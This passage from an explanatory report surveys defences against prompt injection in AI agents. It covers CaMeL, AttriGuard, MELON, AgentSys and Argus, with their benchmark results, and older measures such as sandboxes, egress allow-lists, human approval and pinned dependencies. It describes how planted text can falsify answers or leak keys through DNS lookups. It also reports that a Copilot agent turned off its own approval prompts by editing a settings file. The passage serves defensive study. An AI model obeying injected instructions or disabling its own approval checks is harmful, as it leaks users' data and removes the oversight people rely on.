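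CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer. If the manager asks for a summary of Priya's email, planted text can still make the summary false. It can also make the assistant send Priya the wrong contract, if she is allowed to read it. Somebody has to write the policies, and an overly strict policy triggers so many approval requests that the user may start accepting them without reading. A patient attacker might also infer a private value indirectly, for example if it affects how many times the program contacts a website.

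Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule from October 2025, applies the same caution without special software. If an agent needs all three risky properties the rule lists, Meta asks for human supervision or a fresh session. The rule is a checklist for designers, so it has no attack success rate, and the burden it imposes depends on the product. The sales manager's assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' text, opens private files and sends mail, so a person would have to approve its emails.

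### Checking each action as it happens

Three systems from 2026 are designed to keep the flexibility of an ordinary agent. AttriGuard (He et al., 2026) lets the agent read outside text, then tests why it proposes a particular tool call.

When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the same step again with the outside text rewritten to keep the facts but weaken the commands. If the agent still proposes roughly the same call, the user's request probably prompted it, and AttriGuard allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it. Both runs start from the same history, because separate runs of an agent soon diverge even without an attack. AttriGuard tries several degrees of rewriting. It compares the purpose of the calls instead of their exact text, since a model rarely words the same action identically twice.

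An older system, MELON, reverses this test. According to Wen and colleagues, it hides the user's request and runs the agent on the outside text. If the agent still makes similar calls, the outside text must be directing them.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. No fixed attack succeeded. The agents completed about 3 per cent less of their work and used about twice as many tokens, considerably fewer than with CaMeL. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked and could revise the text after each failure succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5, while rates against the other defences in that test ranged from 29.5 to 82 per cent. AttriGuard therefore gives up CaMeL's guarantee in exchange for a more useful agent. He and colleagues do not aim to prevent false answers or to protect tasks like the to-do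 list, where the user lets the file decide what the agent should do.

AgentSys, from Wen and colleagues, reduces the amount of outside text the main agent receives by having it start a separate worker for each tool call. To find the date of a meeting, for example, a worker reads the whole email in its own context window and returns only a date. Ordinary code checks that the reply has the right format.

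Tests on undefended agents motivated the design. In tasks with four tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when it arrived with the first result, 15.4 per cent with the second, 5.9 per cent with the third and never with the fourth. Wen and colleagues conclude that planted text becomes more dangerous the longer it stays in the context window, because the model processes it again at every step. The agent also has fewer steps left to carry out an instruction that arrives late, which could explain part of the pattern.

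Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19 per cent. With extra checks on the workers' calls and text, it fell to 0.78 per cent on AgentDojo and 4.25 per cent on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed 64.4 per cent of their tasks, compared with 63.5 per cent without protection, perhaps because they had less irrelevant text to process. The format check cannot detect false information in the correct format, so an attacker could still supply a wrong date or account number.

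Argus, built by Kashyap and colleagues, works below the agent, at the level of the operating system. Every program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus compares these requests with its record of what the user asked for. However an attacker words an instruction to steal passwords, the resulting program still has to open the password file. Argus stops only the offending process and reports to the agent what it blocked, so the agent can find another way to finish the task. After too many violations, Argus ends the session.

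The kernel is also out of the agent's reach. In the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, the agent turned off its own approval prompts by editing a settings file. Kashyap and colleagues use this flaw as an example of the attacks they consider, because Argus would still check an attacker's command after the prompts were turned off.

In tests with four models, comprising 126 runs with attacks and 43 without, Argus blocked 74.1 per cent of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1 to 100 per cent depending on the model. The agents kept between 96.8 and 98.4 per cent of their usefulness. The blocking rate is a much weaker result than CaMeL's or AttriGuard's, though the attacks on Argus ran real commands on a real operating system and the tests are not comparable. Companies can add Argus to an existing agent without changing its code. It is less suited to an assistant whose tools run on other companies' servers,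 because activity there does not pass through the local kernel.

### Limits around the model

Some of the most effective measures are older than language models. Administrators use them to contain any program they do not fully trust, and these measures work regardless of what the model has read. The table matches them to the five steps of escalation.

| Defence | Step it can stop | What can still happen |
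|---|---|---|
| Filters, marking and training | Control of an answer, and so every later step | Unfamiliar wording gets through |
| Least privilege | Access to private data; also code execution if the agent has no tool for it | The attacker misuses the permissions that remain |
| Blocked outgoing channels | Transmission of data | Data leaves through an approved service |
| Sandbox | Damage beyond the place where code runs | Code takes whatever is inside the sandbox |
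| Human approval | Any step that needs a tool call | People approve without reading |
| Pinned versions | Reach into other people's software, on the installer's side | The chosen version was already malicious |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Reach into other people's software, on the publisher's side | The attacker takes over the release job itself |

Withholding a permission under least privilege barely affects an agent's usefulness when its task does not need that permission, as with the command line that Cline gave its issue-sorting agent. The rule is harder to apply when the product depends on the permission. A coding agent that cannot run the code it writes is much less useful, so its developers usually put it in a sandbox instead.

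A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, that holds only the files and credentials a task requires. Malicious code can run there, but it cannot reach the developer's other projects. An attacker can still get any access key inside the sandbox and, unless the network rules also cover DNS lookups, can use those lookups to send the key out, as Haryati and Zychlinski demonstrated.

Blocking outgoing channels removes one part of the lethal trifecta but still lets the assistant read private data and text from strangers. It had the clearest result in the Silent Egress experiment, where a list of approved addresses stopped every leak. The list has to be short and current, because EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both sent data out through approved addresses. Blocking also causes missing images and broken links, and prevents agents from visiting sites not yet approved.

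Human approval could stop any tool call, but few of the developers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command. Asking more often is likely to make this worse, since most requests are harmless and each one interrupts the work. Approval is more useful when an application reserves it for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data to a new recipient or publishing a release. The request should also show exactly what will happen, which Cursor's prompt in the tool-poisoning demonstration did not.

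A project can protect itself from malicious new releases by pinning its dependencies, which means naming one exact version of each and ignoring newer ones until a developer changes the entry. Pinning kept users of LiteLLM's Docker image from getting the malicious release. Some version labels can be moved to different code, as happened in the attack on Trivy's tags, so careful projects pin a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the code that changes if the code does. Pinned projects also miss security fixes until someone updates them, and that person has to decide which new releases to trust.

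Publishers can protect themselves by using short-lived credentials instead of storing a publish token for months. The project registers its release workflow with the package registry. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement identifying the project and workflow. The registry checks the statement and returns a credential that expires within minutes, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. With this system, the token used to publish the tampered Cline release would have expired long before 17 February.

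This does not help if the attacker's code runs inside the release job, where it can request a valid credential or alter the package before the job publishes it. The job still needs to build without the shared cache and require a maintainer's approval, as Cline's production releases already did.
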